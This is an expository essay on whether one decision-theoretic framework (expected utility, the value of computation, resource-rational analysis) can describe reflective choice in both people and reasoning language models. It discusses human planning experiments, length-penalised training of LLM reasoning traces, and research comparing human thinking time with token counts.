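# Modelling human and AI reflective choice in one formal framework

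## What reflective choice is and what a common model would have to explain

Decision theory is the formal study of how a chooser's wants and beliefs determine which option it ought to take, or will take. Economists and psychologists apply the theory to people. Computer scientists use much of the same mathematics to build and analyse machines that select actions. In reflective choice, the chooser examines itself as well as its options. For example, a woman weighing two job offers reflects when she asks whether she cares about salary more than she should. Some AI systems now write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and sometimes review and correct earlier steps. This raises the question of whether one formal account of deliberation and reflection could serve both the science of human decisions and the design and study of AI agents, or whether we merely use similar words for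 different things.

### Preference, credence and expected utility

To prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing. Such comparisons rank the options but don't show how far apart they are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4. Utilities therefore measure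 relative distances for one chooser, and a number estimated for one person is not on the same scale as a number estimated for another person or a machine.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Choices can reveal credences too: someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. The expected utility of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, averaged by their probabilities:

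EU(A) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of option A, each p is the chooser's credence that A will lead to that outcome, and each u is the outcome's utility. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk might assign a utility of 10 to staying dry without it, 0 to getting soaked, and 6 to carrying it whatever the weather. If their credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the 6 for taking it. If their credence in rain is above 0.4, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility.

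Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this averaging by starting from choice axioms, which are formal consistency conditions on preferences. Three of these axioms matter most here.

Completeness holds when, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. An investor comparing two similar funds probably satisfies it. A person violates it if they cannot say whether two more people learning to read is better than, worse than or exactly as good as two more people living to sixty.

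Preferences are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A. AI Impacts (2021), a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If she holds an apple, she should be willing to pay a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. These trades, which decision theorists call a money pump, leave her with the fruit she started with and three cents less.

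Independence holds when the preference between two lotteries does not depend on a component they share. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against it in the 1950s. In the version below, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
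| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 because its payoff is certain, and L3 over L4 because the small extra risk seems worth taking. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4, so without the last column the two problems are identical. No assignment of utilities can produce both choices, because with the utility of $0 set at zero, choosing L2 over L1 requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and choosing L3 over L4 requires the reverse.

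One further axiom, continuity, rules out outcomes so bad that a chooser would accept no chance of them, however small. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences over lotteries satisfy all the axioms exactly when those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not imply that the chooser does any arithmetic.

### Deliberation, reaction and reflection

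The formula ranks options that are already on the table. Where they came from, and what the chooser did to compare them, is a separate matter, and here a decomposition by Oliver Sourbut is useful. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, a series of essays that ranges over plants, algorithms and parliaments, splits a deliberation into three operations. *Propose* takes the current state of the system and generates one or more candidates. *Promote* gives each candidate a weight. *Act* turns the weighted candidates into activity. Writing S for the state, X for a candidate, V for a weight and A for the activity:

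Propose: S → {X}

Promote: S, {X} → {V}

Act: {X, V} → A

If the weights are expected utilities and the last step carries out the candidate with the largest weight, the scheme describes the textbook maximiser. It also covers committees, where the weights might be votes, and natural selection, where the mix of genomes shifts without a single winner.

A reaction is the limiting case with exactly one candidate, so promotion has no effect. Sourbut accepts the odd consequence that a rock counts as a reactor, with its ordinary physical behaviour as the only candidate. Deliberation here means a process that generates more than one candidate action, weighs them, and acts on the result.

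Deliberation does not guarantee good results. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, computes one direction of improvement and steps that way, so each step is a reaction. Natural selection is a deliberation because it tests many variants in parallel and keeps those that survive. But it uses vastly more resources than gradient descent for comparable results, because its candidates are close to random. Sourbut concludes that writers on deliberation focus on how candidates are weighed and neglect how they are proposed.

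Reflection is deliberation about the chooser's own reasoning, principles or preferences. Someone might choose whether to trust an estimate or check it, or whether to keep caring about prestige or try to stop. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) makes roughly the same distinction between deliberation, which is thinking out a decision, and reflection, which is a higher-level process that sets the deliberating agent in its context. In the paper's chess example, a strong player looks for good moves against a stranger on the internet. Against her own child, she also considers what the child understands so far and what the game is for, and may pick a line that makes the game more interesting. The paper sorts reflective agents into four tiers. Agents in the lowest tier have a model of themselves and others and can veto an action they were about to take. Those in the highest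 can recast their own models in new terms and so change how they reflect. The paper's claim that mainstream AI lacked reflection altogether dates from April 2023 and rested on a review of architectures that lacked the long written reasoning of today's models.

Under these definitions, a thermostat clearly reacts without reflecting, because each temperature reading leads to one response and there is no weighing in which reflection could occur.

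A chess program generates moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. This is deliberation on any reading, but it is not reflection, because the program chooses only among moves. Many chess programs also manage a clock, however. If a program compares the benefit of searching further with that of moving now, it is making a choice about its own computation, and so it reflects in a thin sense. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

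A person may take the job her father held without thinking of any other, which is a reaction, however important the job is to her life. She may instead compare two offers on pay and distance. Or she may notice that she keeps inventing reasons for the better-paid one, and ask whether she wants to act on that preference.

The hard case is the reasoning model, a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Given two job offers, such a model may list them, compare them, write that it has confused salary before tax with salary after tax, and start again. The trace appears to contain candidates, weights and reflection, but the definitions apply to processes, and the network could in effect have settled the choice before writing the comparison. Only experiments can show how much of the weighing happens in the text.

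Whether a process counts as deliberation also depends on the level of description. In Sourbut's account of an ant colony, the colony compares food sources through scent trails that grow stronger where the food is good, though no single ant needs to compare them. Similarly, a single pass through a language model, which produces the next short piece of text, might be a reaction while the whole trace is a deliberation. A user who asks for five answers and keeps the best has also built a deliberator by combining a reactive generator with human judgement.

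### Two kinds of machine

The chess program and the language model differ in where their aims come from, and for a formal account this matters a good deal.

Some agents have an objective that a designer wrote down. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go, including how to evaluate positions, by playing against itself rather than by imitating human games. Its designers specified winning as the objective, so anyone can check its play against that, even if what it learned is hard to read off its network.

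Nobody writes down a language model's preferences in this way. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a short piece of text) on an enormous body of writing. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model responds. In one common method, people compare or rate responses, and further training makes the kinds they favoured more likely. A reasoning model also learns to write a trace during post-training. Researchers measure traces in tokens, and a longer trace means more computation for the answer. A reward steers much of post-training, but the network does not use the reward when it later answers a question. Training leaves the model with a set of dispositions, which researchers have to infer from its behaviour.

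In that respect the language model resembles a person more than it resembles AlphaZero. An observer must estimate utilities and credences from choices, and Chai and Railton point out that choices heavily underdetermine both, for people as much as for AI systems. Someone who turns down a good bet may dislike risk or may have misjudged the odds, so it is hard to tell goals from ways of thinking. Agents built on language models, which can search the web or make purchases, mix the two kinds, because the user states a goal explicitly and the model's trained dispositions govern how it fills in what the user left unsaid.

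Chai and Railton's working paper is one current view of what people and machines share. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. They are its only two authors, although the ideas grew out of a larger seminar. They wrote the paper in May 2025 and updated it in July 2026. They decline to rank agents on a single scale, and instead list seven capacities that come in degrees:

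- representing the environment, oneself and the behaviours available
- having goals, and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning over time and monitoring oneself
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
- doing all this without outside control

Each system then has a profile across the seven capacities. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and settle on a suitable piece of reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room. People and language-model agents score higher on most of the list. Chai and Railton do not include self-reflection among the seven. They group it with the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, such as episodic memory and self-regulation according to norms. They also see differences between people and today's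 AI systems, which mostly get their end goals from outside, whereas people revise their own. People also have social dispositions from a long evolutionary history that machines lack.

This is a sensible inventory, and the capacities for expectation and decision-making come close to restating expected utility. It is not yet a model, because a profile indicates that a person and a machine can both plan but gives no way to calculate what either will choose.

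### Standard, description and mechanism

A common model could supply three different things. A common standard would be a set of norms for good choice that applies to both people and machines. A common description would be a set of equations that predicts the choices of both. A common mechanism would be a single account of the inner process that is true of both. People who argue about whether humans and AI systems "reason in the same way" often shift from one of these meanings to another.

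The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that philosophers treat expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, while classical economics often uses it as a theory of how they do. The Allais choices illustrate the difference, since someone can hold that independence is the right norm for every chooser and still grant that a great many people violate it. (Others take the same choices as a reason to doubt the norm.) A model can also predict choices accurately without being one anybody would recommend as advice. For example, one equation might predict exactly when a shopper and a shopping agent will both fall into a money pump.

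Matching choices do not show that two choosers use the same process either. A chess program that searches and a stored table of its moves would play identically on every position in the table, but the program deliberates while the table only reacts. Even when two choosers share a process, the same equation may not describe both. They might propose, weigh and act in the same way but think of different candidates, so an equation that takes the menu of options as given could fit one and fail on the other.

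Even if humans and AIs chose by the same mechanism, that would not determine which norms should govern their choices. A woman choosing a career for herself may reasonably give her own interests special weight, but a machine that weighs options the same way on a client's behalf should not give special weight to the interests of the company that built it.

### The danger of emptiness

A common model is easy to get if it is loose enough to fit any behaviour. Grace (2021), writing about whether advanced AI will pursue goals, repeats a point several people had made before, that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever sequence of twitches it produces and 0 to everything else. The fruit trader may also be maximising expected utility, if she enjoys going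 round in circles enough to pay three cents for it.

A single axiom can also be satisfied trivially. Some economists use "prefers" to mean "chooses", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness is then guaranteed, since a chooser who must pick something always does. Sourbut says himself that his scheme can include the rock.

Expected utility is still useful, because it can rule out behaviour when the modeller decides in advance what the chooser cares about. The twitching creature counts as a maximiser only because the modeller assigned utilities to whole histories of behaviour after watching it. If the modeller specifies beforehand that utilities attach to outcomes, such as the fruit and money a trader ends up with, the circular trader no longer counts as a maximiser.

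Economists can measure how much a theory rules out. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generate random artificial data that meets only mild conditions, such as people preferring more money to less, and then fit the theory to it. A theory that fits nearly all the artificial data well rules out little, so its success with real data is less impressive than it looks.

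Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, takes this further by separating a theory's equations from the parameter values that its users consider plausible. She compared expected utility with two rivals: cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and value gains and losses differently, and disappointment aversion, in which results that fall short of expectation get extra weight. The data were the sure amounts that people said were worth as much to them as various two-prize lotteries. The equations alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but the parameter values from earlier research ruled out most of what remained. Einsiedler then tested how much of each theory's predictive success survives when the parameters come from that earlier research instead of being fitted to the new data. On lotteries over gains, expected utility kept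 85 percent of its fitted success, prospect theory 66 percent and disappointment aversion 3 percent.

A model meant for both people and machines must allow them to differ, but that flexibility can also let it fit any data. Each part of a common framework must therefore make predictions that could fail, using the same structure for people and machines with parameters estimated separately for each. Checking those predictions on new choices is necessary but not quite enough. Einsiedler warns that a very permissive theory can pass that check too, because the analyst has still used data to pick its best version. The new choices must include some where the structure rules out certain responses whatever the parameter values.

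The Allais lotteries illustrate this. One could estimate how a person and a language model each value different sums of money from their choices between simple gambles, then give both of them the two Allais problems. Leaving indifference aside, each can answer the pair of problems in four ways. Expected utility allows L1 with L3, or L2 with L4, and rules out the other two combinations whatever the utilities. If both give allowed answers, the same structure fits both, though the parameters may differ because they may value money very differently. If one of them gives a forbidden combination, and expected utility can be made to fit only by adding a term that the other doesn't need, then they did not share the structure. A defender could still rescue expected utility by relabelling the $0 in L1 as "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400", which makes it a different outcome from the $0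 in L3 and removes the contradiction. This is fair only if the defender wrote down the label before seeing the choices.

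## Deciding when to stop thinking

A chess program deciding whether to search for another second or move at once has to estimate the value of more computation. The theory of metareasoning applies this comparison to every decision-maker. Each step of thinking may improve the choice but takes time or effort, and a rational decision-maker acts once the expected improvement no longer justifies another step. This theory is the strongest candidate for a common framework because researchers have already used the same equations to predict how people plan and to train language models.

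### From bounded rationality to resource-rational analysis

In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, published a model of choice for people who cannot compare every option. His chooser sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it, a rule Simon later named satisficing. The broader idea is bounded rationality, which holds that a theory of good choice must account for the limits of the chooser's mind. But satisficing doesn't specify how high the standard should be or how long to keep looking.

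In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard valued an observation by how much it should improve the decision that follows. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), in 1968 Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good separately applied the same method to calculations. A calculation adds no outside information, but it can change the chooser's mind, so it has an expected benefit too. Good wanted to use the method to control search in chess. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the theory in full, with an explicit model of the possible results of each calculation.

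Psychologists then applied it to people. In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) argued that AI, cognitive science and neuroscience were converging on the idea that a mind or machine should look for the decision with the highest expected utility, taking into account the time and other resources the computation uses. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) turned this idea into a research method in *Resource-rational analysis*. A chooser is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. The researcher specifies the problem people face, the mental operations they can use and the resources each operation takes, then derives the best strategy within those limits and compares it with behaviour. If people behave differently, the researcher looks for a limit that the model left out.

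This approach is attractive because one theory might explain both human skill and human error. Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that people disappoint psychologists with their error-prone decisions but inspire computer scientists with the remarkable range of problems a single brain can solve. Shortcuts that save thought would produce both impressions.

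### Computations as actions

The formal problem has four parts. The belief state, b, represents what the chooser currently expects of each option. A computation, c, changes the belief state to b′ without changing the outside world, and the chooser can predict b′ only with some probability. Each computation has a cost. The fourth part is the action of stopping, which the chooser can take at any point and which means carrying out whichever option looks best in the current belief state.

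The value of computation is the expected improvement in the choice from one more step of thought, minus the cost of that step:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | b′) ] − maxₐ EU(a | b) − cost(c)

The first term is the expected utility of the best option after the computation, averaged over the belief states it might lead to. The second is the expected utility of the best option now. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets the value of stopping at zero. The chooser therefore performs the most valuable computation as long as its value is positive, and otherwise acts.

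Suppose a translator whose utility is measured in dollars can take job A, which pays $50, or job B, which is equally likely to pay $80 or $10, depending on terms buried in a long contract. B has an expected value of $45, so without further thought she should take A. If she works through the whole contract, she will learn for certain what B pays. She will then take B if it pays $80 and A otherwise, for an expected value of $65. That is $15 more than she would get by taking A without checking, so she should pay up to $15 to check.

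A quick skim gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time. After a favourable verdict, B has a 0.8 chance of paying $80 and an expected value of $66, so she takes it. After an unfavourable verdict, B is worth $24, so she takes A, which is worth $50. The two verdicts are equally likely, so her expected payoff after skimming is $58, and the skim is worth up to $8.

Suppose that she values her time at 50 cents a minute and that an AI agent could do the same checks for $10 per million tokens.

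| | Perfect check | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the choice | $15.00 | $8.00 |
| Her cost | 20 minutes, $10.00 | 5 minutes, $2.50 |
| Her net gain | $5.00 | $5.50 |
| The agent's cost | 200,000 tokens, $2.00 | 20,000 tokens, $0.20 |
| The agent's net gain | $13.00 | $7.80 |

She should skim and the agent should read everything, even though both follow the same rule. Their choices differ only because they give up different amounts by reading more.

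### Looking one step ahead

The formula above gives the value of a computation as if it were the last. This one-step approximation is easy to calculate, but it misses the value of computations that are useful only in combination.

Suppose the translator can skim repeatedly for $1 a time, with an independent 80 percent chance of being right each time. Her first skim is unfavourable, leaving a 0.2 chance that B is the good job. A favourable second skim would raise that chance only to 0.5, where B is worth $45 and still loses to A. Because the second skim alone cannot change her choice, its one-step value before costs is zero, and under the rule she should stop. But two favourable skims in a row would raise B's value to $66, a gain of $16 over A. This has a 16 percent chance of happening, so the pair is worth $2.56 before costs. She pays for the third skim only if the second is favourable, which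 has a probability of 0.32, so the plan costs $1.32 on average. Since this is less than $2.56, she should carry on.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never recommends more thought when the optimal policy would stop, though it may stop when the optimal policy would continue. They also prove that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. For the translator, perfect information is worth $15, so the limit is an average of 15 skims at $1 each or five at $3.

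There may be no limit on how long a single run of deliberation can last. Hay and colleagues describe a case in which favourable and unfavourable results can keep cancelling out, returning the chooser to where it started. Long runs become exponentially less likely, but the optimal policy permits them. So someone who thinks for longer than a decision was worth may still have been right, at every step, to continue.

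### A test on human planning

Mental steps are hard to observe, so a group of psychologists used mouse clicks to represent them in four experiments published in 2022. In the first, 95 people steered a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Every position hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on a position to reveal its value, but had to wait three seconds each time. At first they could only click outward from the start or from positions already revealed. They could stop clicking and move whenever they liked.

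The optimal model chose clicks by their full value, including the value of the later clicks they made worthwhile. Oh and Gobet (2025) single out that feature in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, a theoretical paper that compares several resource-rational models. The optimal model had one free parameter, the cost of a click, apart from those for random error. The alternatives were random clicking, the one-step rule and 48 heuristic models. Each heuristic model paired one of three search orders (nearest positions first, one path to its end, or the most promising path first) with any combination of four shortcuts, including Simon's satisficing. The researchers fitted the models to each person separately and scored them on rounds held out from the fitting.

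Participants earned 0.92 points a round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. The optimal model predicted the held-out clicks best overall. It was the best model for 45 people, while a heuristic that follows the most promising path first was best for 41 and something else was best for the other nine. The two models differ less than this split suggests, because in this web the optimal strategy mostly follows the most promising path.

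The second experiment, with 298 people, distinguished the models better by varying where the large gains and losses lay. People tended to follow a path to its end when these lay only at the ends of paths, and compared the beginnings of paths when they lay only there. No single heuristic predicts that switch, but the optimal model does. In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere, and they started at the ends and worked backwards when the ends mattered most.

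People also departed from the model. When deciding whether to stop, they paid too little attention to the gap between the best path and the next best. They also preferred to plan forwards where the order made no difference, revealing positions in sequence 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the optimal model. The task made planning easier, since the screen kept a record of what they had revealed and they had practice and immediate feedback. The experiments don't establish how people adjust their planning, but they are good evidence that people can adjust its amount and direction to its costs and benefits in a small problem they have had time to learn.

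### Training language models to ration their reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the same objective into a training reward. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a reasoning trace z is

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ · length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the model's own probability of the correct answer. The last term subtracts a penalty, γ, for every token. For each question the model wrote four traces, and the researchers trained it further on those that scored above the average. They did this for five rounds with two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions in school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

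STaR, an earlier method, selects traces that lead to correct answers and ignores their length. Compared with STaR, the average trace fell from 223 tokens to 171 for the smaller model and from 215 to 146 for the larger one, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

A model can write shorter traces without matching their length to how much thought each question needs, so De Sabbata and colleagues also separated questions the original model could answer without a trace from those it couldn't. With the new reward, the smaller model's traces were 50 percent shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34 percent under STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36 percent under both methods, so the new reward shortened its traces without making it any better at distinguishing questions that needed thought from those that didn't.

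The reward also differs from the value of computation in two ways. First, the term for answering with no trace is the same for all four traces, so it cancels when training compares them with their average. The model learns which of several traces gives better value, and training compares thinking with not thinking only if one of the four happens to be very short. Second, the logarithm rewards a trace that raises the probability of the correct answer from 60 to 90 percent, even though a model that always gives its most likely answer would have been right anyway. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) notes more generally that gaining information and improving the next decision are equivalent when errors carry a logarithmic penalty, but not for decisions in general.

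Other developers have used simpler methods. Arora and Zanette (2025), cited by De Sabbata and colleagues, shortened the traces of reasoning models in mathematics by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. *PRIME* (2025) describes a system that answers quickly, reviews its own steps for gaps and contradictions, and reasons at length only if it finds a problem. Doubt is a reasonable trigger, but it doesn't measure the value of computation. If job A paid $85, the translator would be just as unsure about B's contract, but reading it would be worth nothing.

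Commercial systems now routinely make this kind of decision. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of how one version of GPT-5.1 decides when to think before responding, another adjusts its thinking time to the question, and a router sends each query to the model that suits it. In that description, OpenAI does not specify what objective, if any, the systems use to weigh more thinking against the computing resources it requires.

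The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd argues in *Strategic Reflectivism In Intelligent Systems* (2025) that one key to intelligence in people and machines is switching pragmatically between intuitive and reflective inference to serve competing goals. He extends the claim to groups and to teams of people and AI systems, and he regards long chains of thought as only a superficial sign of reflection. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 16*, he connects the view to the automatic choice between fast and slow answers in AI products.

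Byrd uses "reflective" for slow, careful inference, which need not be about the chooser itself. In this report's terms, such inference is deliberation, and the decision to switch into it is reflective. His claim is plausible as a standard for both human and AI choosers, but on its own it fits almost any pattern of switching, because one can always call a switch pragmatic afterwards. The value of computation makes the claim testable by specifying when a switch is worthwhile, provided that someone first sets the penalty for further computation.

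### Deciding how long to decide

Thinking takes time and computation, and so does working out whether to think. A chooser that calculated the value of every computation would first have to decide whether that calculation was worth doing, and so on without end. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that choosing computations can be harder than solving the original problem, and that most recent studies resort to greedy or approximate solutions. The spider's web had 17 positions, but the problem of choosing which ones to reveal had more than four billion belief states.

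One reply is that a crude calculation may be good enough. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general and built an Othello program on it anyway. The program soundly beat a standard search method that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer of them. This works for a program, but people probably don't escape the regress this way, since the one-step rule predicted their clicks poorly in the planning experiments.

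A better reply is that the chooser doesn't need to do the calculation. It needs only a good policy for when to stop, which it can acquire beforehand. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) proposes that people learn from experience how much planning is worthwhile, and tests several learning mechanisms that might be responsible. De Sabbata and colleagues' models acquire their policy in training, so they don't have to compute the reward when they later answer a question.

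In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) combined the two levels in a single recursive objective. It weighs the rewards of a task against the computation needed to plan for it, including planning how to plan. In two experiments, people's reaction times were consistent with its predictions. The objective shows that the regress is not a contradiction, though someone still has to solve the objective.

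So the regress rules out metareasoning as a description of what choosers calculate, but not as a standard for judging their stopping policies or as a way of predicting them. However, a trained habit of stopping at a certain point may involve no weighing of alternatives, in which case it is a reaction. A person or a language model could then stop at the right moment without reflecting on its own thinking, so a good fit to the theory would not be evidence of reflection.

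### Choosing the cost after the fact

A critic can also object that resource-rational explanations are too easy to construct. If someone skips a useful check, the modeller can say that checking took too much effort, and if they check twice, that it took little. With enough freedom over the cost function, a modeller can make any amount of thinking optimal, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function.

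The complaint is fair if the modeller invents a new cost for each observation, but it has much less force once the modeller fixes the utilities and requires one cost to cover several choices. Suppose skimming the contract is worth $8 to the translator and she refuses to do it. Skimming must then cost her at least $8. If every payment were half as large, the skim would be worth only $4, and if she agreed to it then, no constant cost would fit both decisions. Nor can any cost justify taking B without a check, because B is worth less than A until she learns more.

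The planning experiments provide a real example. A higher cost per click should make people click less, but it should also make them stick more closely to the most promising path, because they settle for a moderate lead. When the cost is low, they have more reason to try an unexplored path, which offers a better chance of something exceptional. Participants who clicked less kept closer to the most promising path (a correlation of −0.48, or −0.35 after the researchers corrected for the pattern that random clicking produces). Choosing a cost only to match the number of clicks would not have guaranteed this correlation.

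The preference for planning forwards is harder to defend. The researchers found it in the data and then suggested that working backwards might take extra mental effort, which is the kind of move the critic objects to. They later tested the idea on a new task, in which 93 people planned a road trip and typed in city names to see hotel prices. The optimal model again predicted behaviour best when it included the forward preference, but a simple nearest-first heuristic did better when the preference was left out. The preference therefore carried over to new material, but the researchers fitted its strength afresh, so the study only partly tested whether the extra effort is fixed.

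The problem is easier with machines in one respect. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ, the penalty for longer thinking, at 0.1 in advance and published it, whereas no one can look up how heavily a person weighs a minute's thought. But that is the penalty used in training. Researchers have to estimate from a finished model's behaviour what trade-off it makes on a new kind of question, as they do with people.

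### Different limits, and who sets the price

People and machines may also face such different limits that a shared formula explains little about both. Griffiths traces many features of human intelligence to three limits. People have limited time, so they must learn from the data of one lifetime. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

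None of these limits applies to machines in the same way. Griffiths calculates that the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. Developers can add hardware and copy what one system has learned directly into another. *Doing more with less* (Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues, 2019) draws the same contrast between AI systems that use ever more computation on specific problems and human minds that spread a fixed amount over many.

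Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to show that different limits lead to different solutions. With enough computation, a machine can store the shortest solution from every position, none longer than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet because they break the problem into subgoals, such as finishing one side first. A psychologist who assumed that every good solver uses subgoals would be wrong about the machine.

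This is a sound objection to a common mechanism, but a weaker one to a common standard, since each solver may be making good use of the resources it has. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where they face the same restrictions, as a space probe might with little power and a slow link to Earth. A formalism can also leave the restrictions unspecified. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) proposes one in which the modeller can represent memory and other cognitive resources as costly things an agent chooses, whether the agent is human or artificial. It provides a language for writing such models and does not specify what the costs should be.

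The costs of thinking are at least partly given for a person, while a machine's depend on people's decisions. Thinking takes up the translator's time and tires her whether or not a modeller includes these costs. De Sabbata and colleagues chose γ to put the reward's two parts on a similar scale, which is sensible for training but has no particular connection to what a token costs anyone. Companies set the price of tokens, and users often choose how hard a model should think.

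In *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, Dubach examined those settings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The setting just above "high" cost about 47 percent more than "high" and scored two points higher on his benchmark measure. The maximum setting cost more than twice as much as "high" and scored four points higher, and the model thought for about 146 seconds before it began to write. Whether two points justify the extra money depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user, which varies by task.

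Waiting is also a cost. If tokens are the only expense, the agent in the worked example should read the whole contract. But if the reading takes 20 minutes while the translator sits idle, and her time is still worth 50 cents a minute, the full cost rises from $2 to $12 and the net gain falls to $3. A two-minute skim costs $1.20 in all and leaves a net gain of $6.80, so the agent should skim. Splitting the contract among ten copies of the agent might remove most of the wait for about the same number of tokens. The translator doesn't have that option when she reads the contract herself.

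The party that pays for the thinking also need not be the one that benefits from it. If the translator has a flat-rate subscription, the provider pays the $2 for the full reading and she receives the $15 improvement. The agent should read on if it counts only her costs and benefits, but it should stop before the first token if it counts only the provider's, leaving aside the risk of losing a customer.

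## Do people and reasoning models spend thought in the same way?

Researchers compare how people and reasoning models spend thought by giving both the same problems, timing the people and counting the tokens in the models' traces. If both weigh the expected improvement from more thought against the time or computation it takes, problems that take people longer should often produce longer traces too, and several studies have found that they do. But the best evidence so far suggests that people and models still differ in when they give up.

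### Seconds and tokens

In November 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and three colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in PNAS. They used seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, is A taller than C?), intuitive judgements about short stories, and ARC puzzles. An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

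The researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because processing time depends heavily on the hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Within a task, the correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average trace length and average human time was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the ARC puzzles took the most.

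The figure of 0.57 is more informative than the figure of 0.97. It means that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in human times among problems of the same kind. The figure of 0.97 rests on only seven points, ranging from simple sums to grid puzzles, and almost any measure of effort would put simple sums and grid puzzles at opposite ends.

A correlation also doesn't measure the overall amount of thinking. If a model wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem, its correlation with human times would stay the same. A model's token counts could therefore correlate perfectly with human times even if it thought far longer than any of the problems warranted.

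### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Dujmović objected that a correlation between two systems' behaviour does not show that they share a mechanism. In Dujmović's analogy, a bird and a car might take longer over the same journeys, but nobody would infer that the car flaps its wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is still worth explaining. According to Hu and Wang, they described the match at the level of what the problems demand of any good solver, and did not claim that people and models follow the same steps. In this report's terms, they defended a common description and left open whether the mechanism is shared.

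The steps that people and reasoning models take often look different. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a trace of more than 7,000 tokens in which DeepSeek-R1 listed coordinates one by one and went back and forth between hypotheses before it reached an abstraction. Across the study's tasks, people used more abstraction and monitored their own thinking more than the models did.

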